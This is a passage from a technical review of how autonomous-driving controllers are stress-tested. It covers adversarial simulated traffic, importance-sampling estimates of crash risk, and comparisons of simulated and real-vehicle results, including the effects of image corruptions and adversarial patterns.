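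CARS is meant to aim for avoidable crashes, but its attacker's reward formula has no term for the reference driver. The formula rewards approaching the tested car, closing in from the side and hitting it. This encourages a gradual approach, which gives a braking driver time to respond and probably explains the high share of avoidable crashes. The share fell to 57.5% on recordings from German roundabouts. Cars there approach from the side more often, and the reference driver cannot steer to avoid them.

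### Replayed and reactive traffic

An attacker that follows a fixed path is easy to reproduce, but it does not adjust when the tested car does something new. If the controller brakes slightly earlier than expected, the attacker may pass harmlessly in front, and the test will miss a weakness. A fixed attacker can also cause false alarms, as other replayed traffic does. STRIVE's scenarios were most often unsolvable when the tested car was hit from behind. Rempe and colleagues point out that the following driver is often to blame for such a crash.

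A reactive attacker avoids the first problem but can make the second worse, because it can keep pursuing a car that tries to escape. It also makes it harder to show that a scenario is solvable. STRIVE and Xiao and colleagues both hold the attacker's path fixed while they look for a way out. A car can escape that fixed path by braking early, but a reactive attacker could brake too and still hit it. A fair check therefore has to run the competent driver against an attacker that can react to it.

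If the attacker reacts but the cars around it replay a recording, the tested car may swerve away from the attacker into a vehicle that won't brake or steer to avoid it. A tester should record which vehicle the tested car hit, and count the crash against the controller only if the scenario could be completed without a crash in that background traffic.

### Reusing scenarios on other controllers

An attacker trained against one controller may exploit habits that others do not share. Comparing controllers on such scenarios could then favour the ones that the attacker never trained on. Chen and colleagues checked this with two drivers, Expert and the learned planner PlanT, an earlier version of PlanT 2.0. They trained attackers against each one and tested both drivers against all the attackers. These are the collision rates in Town05:

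| Attacker | Trained against | Expert crashes | PlanT crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | – | 0% | 1% |
| No feasibility limit | Expert | 36% | 61% |
| No feasibility limit | PlanT | 26% | 45% |
| FREA | Expert | 4% | 10% |
| FREA | PlanT | 5% | 9% |

The unlimited attacker trained against Expert was more dangerous to PlanT than the one trained against PlanT itself. It had apparently become more aggressive in general instead of specialising in Expert's weaknesses, perhaps because Expert is harder to hit. In Town05, FREA's results hardly depended on which driver it had trained against. The training driver mattered somewhat more in Town02, where PlanT crashed in 10% of runs against one FREA attacker and 17% against the other.

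Expert ranks ahead of PlanT in ordinary traffic, against FREA and against the unlimited attackers, so the matching order does not distinguish FREA from those attackers, although Chen and colleagues see it as an advantage of FREA. The crash rates are also noisy. In what appears to be the same set-up, the unlimited attacker made Expert crash in 30% of Town02 runs in one experiment and 40% in another.

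Xiao and colleagues tested their attacker against two planners it had not trained against. The reference driver could have avoided 87.8% and 86.0% of the resulting crashes, compared with 88.7% for the original planner. The scenarios therefore remain fair when reused, but these percentages cover only runs that ended in a crash, so they do not show whether the scenarios remain equally dangerous.

To compare controllers, a tester can pool the scenarios generated against each one and run every controller on the whole pool. A controller that does badly only on the scenarios tuned to it has a specific weakness, while one that does badly on all of them is probably worse at handling dangerous traffic. Searching separately for each controller's worst scenarios is better for finding defects, but it tests each controller on different scenarios.

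### Adversarial traffic in generated camera images

The methods so far control vehicles on a map, so they can test planners that receive vehicle positions. Testing a camera-based model trained on real images also requires realistic pictures of the altered traffic. *Driving in Corner Case* (Geng, Du and colleagues, December 2025) combines traffic control with image generation in a closed-loop platform. MetaDrive moves the vehicles, and a generative model uses the positions of the vehicles and lane markings to draw what the car's cameras would see.

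Each test has two runs. In the first, the other cars replay a recording, and the platform stores the tested model's path. A prediction network then proposes 32 paths for one of the other cars, the attacker. The platform scores each path by how likely it is, how soon it would collide with the tested model's stored path, and how smooth it is. In the second run, the attacker follows the path with the highest score.

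Geng and colleagues tested UniAD and VAD on 500 recorded traffic segments:

| Model | Traffic | Segments completed | Driving score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | replayed | 86.7% | 0.683 |
| UniAD | adversarial | 39.8% | 0.356 |
| VAD | replayed | 80.6% | 0.615 |
| VAD | adversarial | 40.8% | 0.340 |

This driving score is the average *NAVSIM* score multiplied by the share of the route completed, so it is not comparable with CARLA's driving score. UniAD completed more segments than VAD in replayed traffic but about the same number in adversarial traffic, where the gap of one percentage point on 500 segments could easily be chance.

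The drop is large, but it does not show how many of the crashes a competent driver would have avoided. Geng and colleagues do not report checking whether each crash was avoidable, and their scoring favours paths that lead to early collisions, which leave the least time to react. The models also chose a new path only twice a second, so a car could take up to half a second to detect a cut-in. That delay alone can exceed the 0.35 seconds that the UN formula allows before braking.

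The generated images are another possible cause of the failures. UniAD's object detection score (mean average precision) was 18.5 on these images, compared with 37.9 on the original photographs. Geng and colleagues conclude from an example that the attack caused the failures, not the image quality, because both models passed the same scene without an attacker. But a model that detects vehicles poorly may pass an undisturbed scene and still crash when it has to detect a car in its path. Running a planner that receives the true positions through the same 500 scenarios would help to separate the two causes. If it avoided most of the crashes, the scenarios would be solvable and the fault would lie in the models or the images.

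### The case for unfair scenarios

An engineer looking for defects may not need fair scenarios. Rempe and colleagues ran their rule-based planner with many different settings and labelled a scenario "impossible" if the planner crashed with every one. Most scenarios with a car approaching head-on or from behind were in this group. They showed that the planner could not change lanes, which no change of settings could fix. Discarding the "impossible" scenarios would have removed this evidence.

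That example supports only the narrower conclusion, though, that the tested planner should not decide which scenarios are solvable. STRIVE had apparently already removed the unsolvable ones by searching for a way out, so a car able to leave its lane could have escaped. The same objection applies to using any other single planner to decide solvability.

Realism filters can also remove real dangers. A model trained on crash-free recordings assigns a low probability to behaviour that leads to crashes, but some people do drive on the wrong side of the road. How often this happens matters for estimating risk, but an engineer doesn't need to know it to fix a controller defect that such a scenario exposes.

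A tester can tell a good controller from a bad one even when a crash is unavoidable. In the 10-metre cut-in, a controller that brakes as assumed in the formula hits the other car at 4.7 m/s, while one that does not brake hits it at 10 m/s, with about four and a half times the energy. Both count as one collision, so a tester who uses unsolvable scenarios should report impact speed instead of a collision count.

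Unfair scenarios can lead engineers to make the car worse. When Rempe and colleagues tuned their planner on both ordinary and adversarial scenes, its collision rate fell from 68.6% to 51.4% in the adversarial scenes but rose from 4.6% to 6.0% in ordinary traffic. Adding a separate mode for dangerous situations brought the ordinary rate back to 4.6%, and the adversarial rate was then 54.3%. Traffic unlike anything in their training data can also make learned controllers fail in ways that would never matter on a road, and engineers may spend months fixing these failures.

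Testers can search for defects with unfair scenarios, then confirm them with fair ones. After a crash, they can make the scenario gradually easier until the controller stops crashing. In the cut-in example, a controller that crashes at 10 metres but not at 12 meets the UN formula. If it still crashes at 15 metres, where the collision is avoidable under the formula and the reference driver avoids it, the controller has a defect.

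## Can failures found by searching be turned into a risk on the road?

A search that makes a controller crash shows that the crash can happen, at least in the simulator. Researchers call this kind of search falsification, and it succeeds if it finds a single crash. Estimation measures how often the controller would crash on the road, which also depends on how often it meets the conditions that make it crash. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, object that falsification doesn't show how likely each failure is, which engineers need to know when they decide which failures to fix first.

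### One truck, three failure rates

In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial planner for self-driving trucks. In their simulation, a car cuts in ahead of the truck while software adds an error to the truck's perception of the car's position. They assumed that the error along the road has a standard deviation of 1 metre plus 2% of the distance to the car.

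| How the software chose the errors | Runs | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the assumed noise | 2,000 | 0% |
| DiFS, a generative model retrained on its own most dangerous samples | 300 | 3.1% |
| AST, a reinforcement-learning agent rewarded for likely collisions | 300 | 94.6% |

The planner and the manoeuvre stayed the same, and only the choice of errors changed. The figures of 3.1% and 94.6% therefore measure how well the search works, not the chance that the truck crashes when a car cuts in. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) defines its failure rate in the same way, so a high rate means that the search uses little computing on harmless runs.

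In *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025), a scenario generator raised one collision rate in one-way traffic from 1.7% to 20%. Neither rate is a believable risk for an ordinary motorway trip. Even 1.7% is about one crash in 60 trips, and human drivers crash far less often than that.

### What miles without a crash can prove

Random testing gives a direct estimate of the failure rate, but rare failures may never appear. If a controller fails with probability $p$ in each of $N$ independent trials, the chance of seeing no failure is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure probability that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

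$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

The truck's 2,000 clean runs are therefore compatible with a collision in up to 0.15% of such cut-ins, or one in 667.

American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a car is no worse, testers need $3/(1.09 \times 10^{-8}) \approx 275$ million miles without a death. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports this figure from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover the distance. If one person died during the test, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. *Driving to Safety* concludes that test-driving alone cannot provide sufficient evidence of safety.

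*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list, objects that this calculation ignores everything known about the car before the test. Suppose other evidence already makes engineers 90% sure that a car is as safe as human drivers, and the only other possibility is a death rate ten times as high. About 7.6 million miles without a death would then raise their confidence to 95%. If the other possibility is a rate only twice as high, they would need about 69 million miles. Both distances are well below 275 million miles, but the reduction depends on the initial 90%, which test miles cannot justify.

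Simulated trips are easier to run in large numbers than real ones. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) reports about 800 million random simulations of a simple junction, run over three weeks, that produced some 5,000 failures, or one in 160,000 runs. Running that many is practical only when each simulation takes very little computing. O'Kelly and colleagues found that simulations with camera images took about 15 times as long as those without.

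### Weighting each failure by its likelihood

Importance sampling combines a search with an estimate. The tester makes dangerous situations more common than they are in reality, then gives each failure a weight that corrects for this. Let $q(x)$ be the natural probability of situation $x$ and $s(x)$ the probability with which the test selects it. After $n$ runs, the estimated failure probability is

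$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,F(x_i), \qquad w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{s(x)},$$

where $F(x_i)$ is 1 if the controller fails in run $i$ and 0 otherwise.

As an invented example, suppose that on 1 in 100,000 trips a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked lorry. The tester stages this in half of 1,000 runs, and the car fails in 200 of them. Each failure has the weight $0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002$, so

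$$\hat P = \frac{200 \times 0.00002}{1{,}000} = 0.000004,$$

or 4 in a million trips. The unweighted failure rate, 20%, is 50,000 times as high. The result also makes sense without the formula, because the car failed in 40% of about 500 staged encounters, and 40% of 1 in 100,000 is 4 in a million.

The random error of this estimate is about 6%. Ordinary sampling would need more than 60 million trips to be as precise.

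However, the estimate of 4 in a million covers only the pedestrian. The other 500 or so runs were ordinary trips, and with no failures among them the tester can rule out only a failure rate above $3/500 = 0.6\%$, which is 1,500 times the estimate. Importance sampling gives precise estimates for the dangers that the tester chose to sample more often, but estimates for everything else may remain very imprecise.

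### Wrong exposure and missing failures

If pedestrians actually step out on 1 in 10,000 trips, the true risk is 40 in a million, not 4. More simulation would only narrow the error bars around the wrong number, without revealing the mistake.

Exposure is hard to estimate accurately because it includes how other people drive. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* that standard rule-based traffic models cannot easily reproduce the full variety of individual drivers. O'Kelly and colleagues accept that their estimates depend on an accurate traffic model, but argue that a search can still find dangerous scenarios when the model is wrong.

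Sensor errors raise the same difficulty. Warner and colleagues' noise model gives each time step its own random error, so the chance that 20 errors in a row put the car more than one standard deviation too far left is about $10^{-16}$. A misaligned sensor could produce that sequence on every trip, so an estimate based on independent noise would make a common fault look practically impossible.

If the test can never select a type of failure, the estimate leaves out that failure's risk, however many runs the tester adds. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) notes that falsification methods, which search for failures, tend to settle on a single way of failing, and Warner and colleagues report that AST is also susceptible to this. DiFS found more varied and more likely collisions, but only nine in 300 runs. In four of the nine, the truck could not have braked hard enough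 to avoid the car.

Testers can leave some runs unaltered, so that every natural failure has a chance to appear. This removes the error on average but may not help in any single test. Suppose only 10% of runs are ordinary trips, and an unsuspected fault causes a crash on 1 in 100,000 natural trips. That crash would appear in one test run in a million, with a weight of 10. A test of 1,000 runs has a 99.9% chance of missing it and giving an estimated crash rate of about 4 in a million when the true rate is 14 in a million. If the test does catch it, the estimate would jump to about 1%.

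### From a motorway to a small town

O'Kelly and colleagues were early to apply importance sampling to complete driving systems, including an end-to-end model that uses camera images. They simulated six vehicles on about 2 kilometres of a Californian motorway and trained neural networks to imitate the drivers in recorded traffic. Their search, the cross-entropy method, runs a batch of simulations, picks out the most dangerous ones and shifts the sampling towards similar conditions. The sampling shifted towards simulations in which the other cars started in positions that boxed in the tested car, and the cars behind it drove about 20% faster.

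The method made evaluation 2 to 20 times faster than ordinary random simulation. O'Kelly and colleagues reported that, with $P$ processors working in parallel, it was 10 to $300P$ times faster than real-world driving.

The smaller factor leaves out the runs needed to learn where to sample. In one comparison with a lidar-based controller, 100,000 weighted runs gave an estimated probability of a dangerous event of 19.8 in a million, with a standard error of 8.9. The same number of ordinary runs had a standard error of 14.1. But learning where to sample had already taken 500,000 runs. Using all 600,000 for ordinary simulation would have cut the standard error to about 4.5. The method becomes worthwhile when failures are rarer or when testers can reuse the learned sampling.

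Longer and busier scenes are harder, because a run's weight is the product of many ratios, one for each altered decision by each vehicle. If 1,000 ratios are all 0.99, the weight is about 0.00004, and a few runs with much larger weights can dominate the estimate. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) describes a related problem in training the vehicles that create the danger. If only one moment in a million is dangerous, almost all the training data contains no information about how to cause a crash and adds noise to what the network learns.

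Dense reinforcement learning, which Feng, Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes the uninformative moments and trains only on the dangerous ones. Liu and Feng show that, under idealised assumptions, this leaves the average training signal unchanged. For events that make up a millionth of the data, it reduces the signal's variance by a factor of at least a million.

In the 2023 tests, a real car drove on test tracks among virtual vehicles trained this way. Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) reports a 99.99% reduction in test miles, which is a factor of 10,000, but the article's headline gives 1,000. The gain depends on how rarely the tested car crashes, so no single factor applies to every controller.

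Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a successor in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* and report its results in *Part II*. At each dangerous moment, the software finds the vehicle most likely to cause a crash and changes only that vehicle's behaviour. The others drive naturally, so their ratios are 1 and do not make the weights more variable.

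The team tested Autoware on a simulated route with traffic lights and roundabouts. After about 3,500 laps, they estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate for human drivers in Michigan. Collision rates were much higher in 14 sets of staged situations. Autoware hit pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk in 79% of cases and oncoming cars that drifted into its lane in 71%, though it never hit a car that cut in. Engineers can use these percentages to see which skills Autoware lacks, but the weighted figure of 3.01 is the estimate of how often it would crash in the simulated traffic.

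The weighted crash rate omits all perception failures, because Autoware received the true positions of other road users. The test software also chose dangerous manoeuvres by estimating how a human driver would respond, so it may rarely provoke failures specific to Autoware.

Simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the real data. This match is only partial evidence that the traffic model is well calibrated, because the team had tuned the simulated drivers' mistakes to match real crash statistics. The factor of 1,000 may also be too high if the real records omit minor bumps, since the simulation counts impacts below 5 mph.

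Autoware's crash rate was also easy to estimate because it crashed often. It had one crash every 330 miles, so ordinary simulation could measure the rate to within about 10% in 33,000 miles. For a car as safe as a human driver, the same precision would take 33 million miles, so importance sampling would be far more useful.

### Pairing real drives with simulated ones

Testers can also use simulation to make a real-world measurement more precise. In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this by replaying real drives in a simulator that reconstructs the recorded scenes. For each of $n$ real drives they had a real measurement $F_i$, such as the distance to the nearest vehicle, and the simulator's value $G_i$ for the same drive. They also had simulated values $G'_j$ for $k$ further drives. Their estimate of the real average is

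$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(F_i-\beta G_i\right)+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta G'_j,$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly the simulated values count. Statisticians call $G$ a control variate.

The method corrects for luck in the choice of real drives. Suppose the nearest vehicle was 10.6 metres away on average in the real drives and 10.5 metres away in their simulated copies, but only 9.4 metres away in the much larger simulated set. The real drives were probably easier than usual. With $\beta = 0.85$, the estimate falls to $10.6 - 0.85 \times (10.5 - 9.4) \approx 9.7$ metres. If the simulator always adds half a metre, the estimate doesn't change, because the error appears in both simulated averages and cancels out.

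The gain depends on the correlation $\rho$ between real and simulated values:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(F)}{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{k+n}\rho^2\right).$$

Luo and colleagues used 138 real and 781 extra simulated drives through intersections, and 75 real and 423 extra simulated drives on curvy roads. They measured the distance to the nearest vehicle and the distance from the centre of the lane. For both measures, the correlations between real and simulated results were above 0.9, and using the simulated drives reduced the variance of the estimated average by 69.5% to 82.9%. In the best case, with a correlation of 0.995, 138 real drives combined with simulation gave as precise an average as 807 real drives alone.

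A simulator does not always help this much. When Luo and colleagues measured how well a four-legged robot followed speed commands, the correlation was only 0.07 and the variance fell by 0.3%. They also combined open-loop results with closed-loop ones in nuPlan. For path error near long vehicles, 350 closed-loop runs with open-loop data were as informative as 715 closed-loop runs alone. Recorded data can therefore reduce the number of closed-loop runs needed, even when it cannot replace them entirely.

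*Sim2Val* does not solve the problem of rare crashes, because if none of the 138 real drives ends in a crash, the real crash measurement is always 0 and there is no correlation for the method to use. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the method estimates averages, not the extreme cases that matter most for safety. It also assumes that both sets of drives are random samples of the same conditions, whereas testers often collect interesting drives. A high correlation in ordinary driving may not hold under an attack.

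### Does an attack have a natural frequency?

Testers can measure, even if poorly, how often they should expect rain, careless drivers and some crude forms of interference, such as vandalised signs. An optimised attack has no stable frequency, because an attacker may use it more often once it has worked. Importance sampling therefore has no stable $q(x)$ from which to compute valid weights.

A tester can still divide the risk into two parts:

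$$\text{attack crashes per mile} = \text{attempts per mile} \times P(\text{crash}\mid\text{attempt}).$$

Simulation can estimate only the second factor, and only for the attacks the tester tried. The tester can then calculate how rare attempts must be for the risk to be acceptable. If an attack causes a crash in 40% of attempts, and society will accept one such crash per 100 million miles, the car is acceptable only if attempts are rarer than one per 40 million miles. Security experts can judge whether that is plausible from the access, equipment and effort the attack requires. Molina-Markham and colleagues' estimate of how long an attacker would have to search for a working stop sign is evidence of this kind.

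A safety argument can also set a limit on errors instead of estimating how often they occur. Warner and colleagues treat their noise model as a specification for the sensors, not a measurement of them, and argue that a truck whose sensors meet it should be at least as safe as in the simulation. For attacks, the equivalent claim is that the car avoids a crash under every change within a stated perturbation budget. This claim also needs separate evidence that the assumed attacker cannot exceed the budget. A random-noise model is poorly suited to this claim because it makes large errors unlikely but still possible, and an attacker can choose them deliberately.

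Coverage is another substitute for frequency. In their staged tests, Liu and colleagues spread the cases over the whole range of avoidable situations and place them more densely where the danger is greater. They assume that a car which passes one case will also pass similar ones. That assumption is reasonable for a cut-in described by two numbers, the gap and the difference in speed, but much less so for camera images under attack, where a tiny change can turn a pass into a failure. Covering attacks therefore requires strong, adaptive searches.

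Attempts per mile can also mislead because attacks do not affect cars independently. Suppose someone paints a pattern at a junction where 500 cars with the same software pass each day, and 40% of them crash. This counts as one attempt, but the operator could expect the first crash within two or three cars and about 200 crashes in a day. The total harm then depends mostly on how quickly the operator notices the crashes and stops sending cars through the junction.

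## Do weaknesses found in simulation appear on a real vehicle?

Engineers can use a crash rate from a simulator to judge how a controller will perform on the road only if the simulated car fails where the real one would. Checking this requires running the same test in simulation and on a real vehicle. The most direct comparisons so far have used scale model cars.

### Six sources of error

Lambertenghi and colleagues divide a driving test into six components in their October 2026 mapping of research on the reality gap. The last column gives examples of how an error in each component could affect a robustness test.

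| Component | What it covers | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | The road, its surroundings and the weather | A simulated wet road lacks the reflections that confuse a real camera |
| Actors | Other road users and how they behave | Replayed cars cannot brake, so they cause collisions that human drivers would prevent |
| Perception | The sensors and the data they deliver | A printed pattern has different colours in real sunlight |
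| Localization | The car's estimate of its own position | A GPS rule corrects a bad plan in simulation, where the position is exact, but not on a street where it is metres off |
| Actuation | Steering, brakes, throttle and the car's motion | The simulated car turns more tightly than the real one and so recovers from an error that would take the real car off the road |
| Computing hardware | The car's computer and the driving software on it | The simulator pauses while the network computes, so slow planning does no harm |

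An experiment can mix real and simulated components. For example, a real car can drive among virtual traffic, or its computer can process simulated images. So saying that a controller was tested "on real hardware" means little unless the team lists which components were real.

An error in a component matters only if it changes the outcome of the test. Suppose a simulated car brakes at 6 m/s² and the real one at 5.7 m/s², a 5% error. From 30 mph, the simulated car stops in 15.0 metres and the real one in 15.8. Both cars stop in time if a pedestrian is 25 metres ahead, but if the pedestrian is 15.5 metres ahead, the simulated car stops in time and the real one hits the pedestrian at just under 2 m/s.

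### What 235 studies leave unknown

Lambertenghi and colleagues selected 235 studies from 4,195 publications. Of these, 76% propose a way to reduce the gap between simulation and reality, and the rest only measure it. Perception is the most common subject, and none of the studies is mainly about localization.

The mapping sorts the studies' measurements into four families: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Only 61 studies report measurements from more than one family, and only three cover all four. So studies that make simulated images look more realistic usually don't measure whether the car also drives more realistically. Collisions or other safety outcomes are reported in 34 studies, but only eight report how often the car passed the test or a driver had to take over.

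Testers therefore cannot yet learn from the literature how often a simulator error changes a verdict from pass to fail. Even the 61 studies may have measured several things without showing that one caused another.

To check whether weaknesses found in simulation appear on a real vehicle, researchers need to run the same scenarios in both and count separately the failures that occur only in simulation and those that occur only on the vehicle. A single agreement rate can mislead. If a real car passes 950 of 1,000 scenarios, a simulator in which the car passes every scenario matches the real results 95% of the time but misses all 50 failures.

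### 285 pairs of laps with a model car

*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) compared a 1:16-scale car with a simulated copy. One of three neural networks steered each car from camera images around an 11-metre indoor track with no traffic. Every network first completed 50 undisturbed laps in each environment. The team then tested each network with 19 image corruptions at five severities, running one simulated lap and one real lap for each combination.

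The car left the road at least briefly in 69% of the simulated laps and 72% of the real ones, but the results within individual pairs of laps often differed. The team scored each lap by whether the car recovered after leaving the road and how far it had got. The two scores matched in 58% of pairs, the simulated lap was worse in 15%, and the real lap was worse in 27%.

The gap also depended on the type of corruption. The table shows how often the car left the track and did not recover:

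| Corruption | Pairs of laps | Simulation | Real track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 60 | 83% | 82% |
| Noise | 60 | 65% | 68% |
| Blur | 75 | 48% | 76% |
| Brightness, contrast and saturation | 45 | 47% | 80% |
| Lower resolution | 45 | 13% | 18% |

Blur and changes in light account for 36 of the 39 additional failures on the real track. A plausible reason is that images from a moving camera in a real room already have some blur and uneven light, which the simulator leaves out, and the corruption adds to them.

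For a safety test, the most important cases are those that the simulated car survived. In a follow-up analysis of 86 such cases, the real car failed in 25, or 29%. Stocco and colleagues tried to predict these failures by measuring how uncertain the network had been in simulation. Repeating only the more uncertain half of the cases on the real track would have exposed 21 of the 25 failures. The four missed failures are 16% of the real failures. Stocco and colleagues report them as 5% because they divide by all 86 cases.

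The comparison used one set of networks trained on simulated images and another trained on real ones, so some of the differences may come from the networks rather than the simulator.

### One controller in four kinds of test

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, avoided this problem by using the same controllers in every test. They also worked with a model car, and they replaced the simulated parts with real ones step by step:

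- In simulation, both the car and its sensor data were virtual.
- In vehicle-in-the-loop tests, the real car moved around the room, but the controller received simulated sensor data for the car's current position.
- In mixed reality, the controller received real sensor data with simulated objects inserted.
- In the real test, nothing was simulated.

One controller was an end-to-end model, trained on real driving, that steers from camera images. The other was a modular system that finds obstacles with a depth sensor and plans a path around them. The table gives the number of failed runs.

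| Scenario | Controller | Simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles on straight sections | Each of the two | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Obstacles in and just after a bend | End-to-end | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Obstacles in and just after a bend | Modular | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Unfamiliar room | End-to-end | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
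| Unfamiliar room | Modular | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The end-to-end model showed a weakness at the bend in simulation that did not appear on the real vehicle, and a weakness in the unfamiliar room on the real vehicle that did not appear in simulation. A tester therefore cannot correct the results by assuming that the simulator is always too strict or always too lenient.

The intermediate tests traced the failures to perception. The simulated car moved quite differently from the real one, and its turning circle to the left was 45% too small. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing removed almost all of this error, but the end-to-end model still failed every run at the bend until it received real images. The modular system's failures also came from perception. When the team gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles, the system completed all eight real runs.

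The samples are small. The end-to-end model's result at the bend is unlikely to be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.008), but the evidence is weaker for the modular system at the bend (p = 0.08) and for the unfamiliar room (p = 0.1).

Mixed reality matched the number of failures in real-world tests in every scenario, partly because most of each mixed image is real, so the controller sees the actual room and lighting. An attack pattern inserted in the same way would not be altered by printing, lighting or the camera lens. Mixed reality could then show how the car responds to the pattern, but not whether a printed copy would work.

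### 72 disturbances on a full-size Volkswagen

In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (July 2026), researchers altered the sensor data of a full-size Volkswagen Passat while it drove at 20 km/h along a 450-metre public street. The street had three curves, no lane markings and parked cars that partly blocked the lane. A test at this speed on one street covers little of what a car meets in traffic, but it includes real motion, sensors and delays.

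The team tested Autoware Mini, which detects obstacles with lidar and follows a planned path, and a small end-to-end network that steers from camera images. They used 41 camera and 31 lidar disturbances. The team ran 298 tests on recorded data and another 298 with recordings replayed on the car's computer. They then made 119 drives with disturbed sensor data and 30 more for a retraining experiment.

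The study compares results on recorded data with results on a real car, without testing in simulation. It therefore shows how poorly open-loop results can predict real driving, but not how well a simulator such as CARLA would have predicted it.

| Disturbance | Effect on recorded data | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Camera: high-pass filter, which keeps mainly edges and fine detail | Steering error of 0.10 | Collision after 96% of the route at the highest severity |
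| Camera: synthetic raindrops | Steering error of 0.80 | Route completed at the highest severity |
| Lidar: impulse noise | 96% of detections kept | Failure at all three severities |
| Lidar: randomly removed points | 74% of detections kept | Route completed at the highest severity |

The steering error is the average squared change in the steering command, with the command measured in radians. An error of 0.10 corresponds to a typical change of about 18° at the steering wheel, and 0.80 to about 51°. The 18° change preceded a collision near the end of the route, but the 51° change did not cause a failure.

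Across all the camera disturbances, the steering error on recorded data had a correlation of 0.56 with the failure rate on the road. But none of the five settings with the largest errors were among the five worst on the road. For lidar, the correlation between lost detections and failures was 0.40. During the drives, parked cars briefly disappeared from the lidar system's detections. Such a gap barely changes an average over many frames, but the planner may need those frames to steer around the car.

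The individual results are less certain than the overall pattern. The team started at the highest severity and moved down until the car completed the route, usually with one drive per setting. With the high-pass filter, the car completed the route one level below the maximum severity, although the steering error on recorded data was almost the same at every level. One drive is not enough to tell whether a collision was due to the higher severity or to chance.

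Real raindrops were more dangerous than synthetic ones. With water on the windscreen, the same network failed all three drives after 35% to 61% of the route. The route may explain part of the difference, because these drives were attempted on the whole street, while the tests with synthetic drops used a shorter stretch. But the network had completed the whole street three times in normal conditions.

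Some disturbances were never tested on the road because they took too long to compute. Two detailed snow models took an average of 22 and 36 seconds per lidar scan, but the limit for live driving was 0.2 seconds, so the team used a simpler version. A more realistic disturbance may therefore be too slow to use in a live test.

Even crude imitations of disturbances can help engineers improve a controller. A camera network retrained on synthetically disturbed images completed all 12 drives with a wet road, mud, glare or raindrops, while the original network completed one of 12. Both networks had learned to drive on the test street, so the benefit may be smaller elsewhere.

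### Optimised attacks on real hardware

There is much less evidence about attacks. Stocco and colleagues also tested one optimised attack on the simulated and the real model car. The attack adds a fixed pattern to every camera image, or only to images taken near a bend, to push the steering to one side. The simulated car failed in 32 of 36 conditions and the real car in 22. The two cars scored the same in 20 conditions, and the simulated car did worse in the other 16.

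The real car usually did worse than the simulated one under corruptions, but adversarial attacks tended to affect it less. Stocco and colleagues suggest that the variety and noise in real images make the attack pattern less effective. They conclude that developers can reliably test adversarial attacks in simulation alone, since simulation tends to overestimate their danger.

That conclusion is too broad to draw from 36 pairs covering one type of attack and three kinds of network. The team designed the patterns separately for the simulated and the real networks, so the real car may have faced a weaker attack. Half of the 16 mismatches involved a single network, Chauffeur, which completed every attacked lap on the real track. The software added the pattern directly to the images, so the experiment did not test printed patterns.

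Other work tests attacks only in simulation or only on a real vehicle. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, attacked small robot cars driving at 1 to 2 m/s, with ten trials for each attack. Both an iterative attack on the camera images and false lane lines from a projector changed the steering. The study has no matching simulation, and it mainly measures the change in steering rather than the number of crashes.

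The effect of the iterative attack is also hard to interpret. Computing it on the car reduced the frame rate by 68.5%, so the car was reacting to images that were older as well as altered. The attack also started from random noise of up to 1 unit per image value, and its ten optimisation steps of 0.01 could change each value by at most 0.1, a tenth of the permitted noise. Nguyen and colleagues compared steering with its average over an undisturbed run, so ordinary cornering also adds to the measured effect.

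*METADV* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a software platform for paired tests. It links CARLA to two laboratory vehicles and five commercial car models and supports 23 digital and ten physical attacks, but the paper reports no measured results. In a separate experiment, printed signs rarely fooled commercial cars, but that experiment compared the cars with public detectors, not with a simulated drive. Among these studies, only Stocco and colleagues compare simulated and real driving directly, using 36 pairs of laps with a model car. None of the studies pairs a simulated attack with the same attack on a full-size car.

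### Repeated runs and rival simulators

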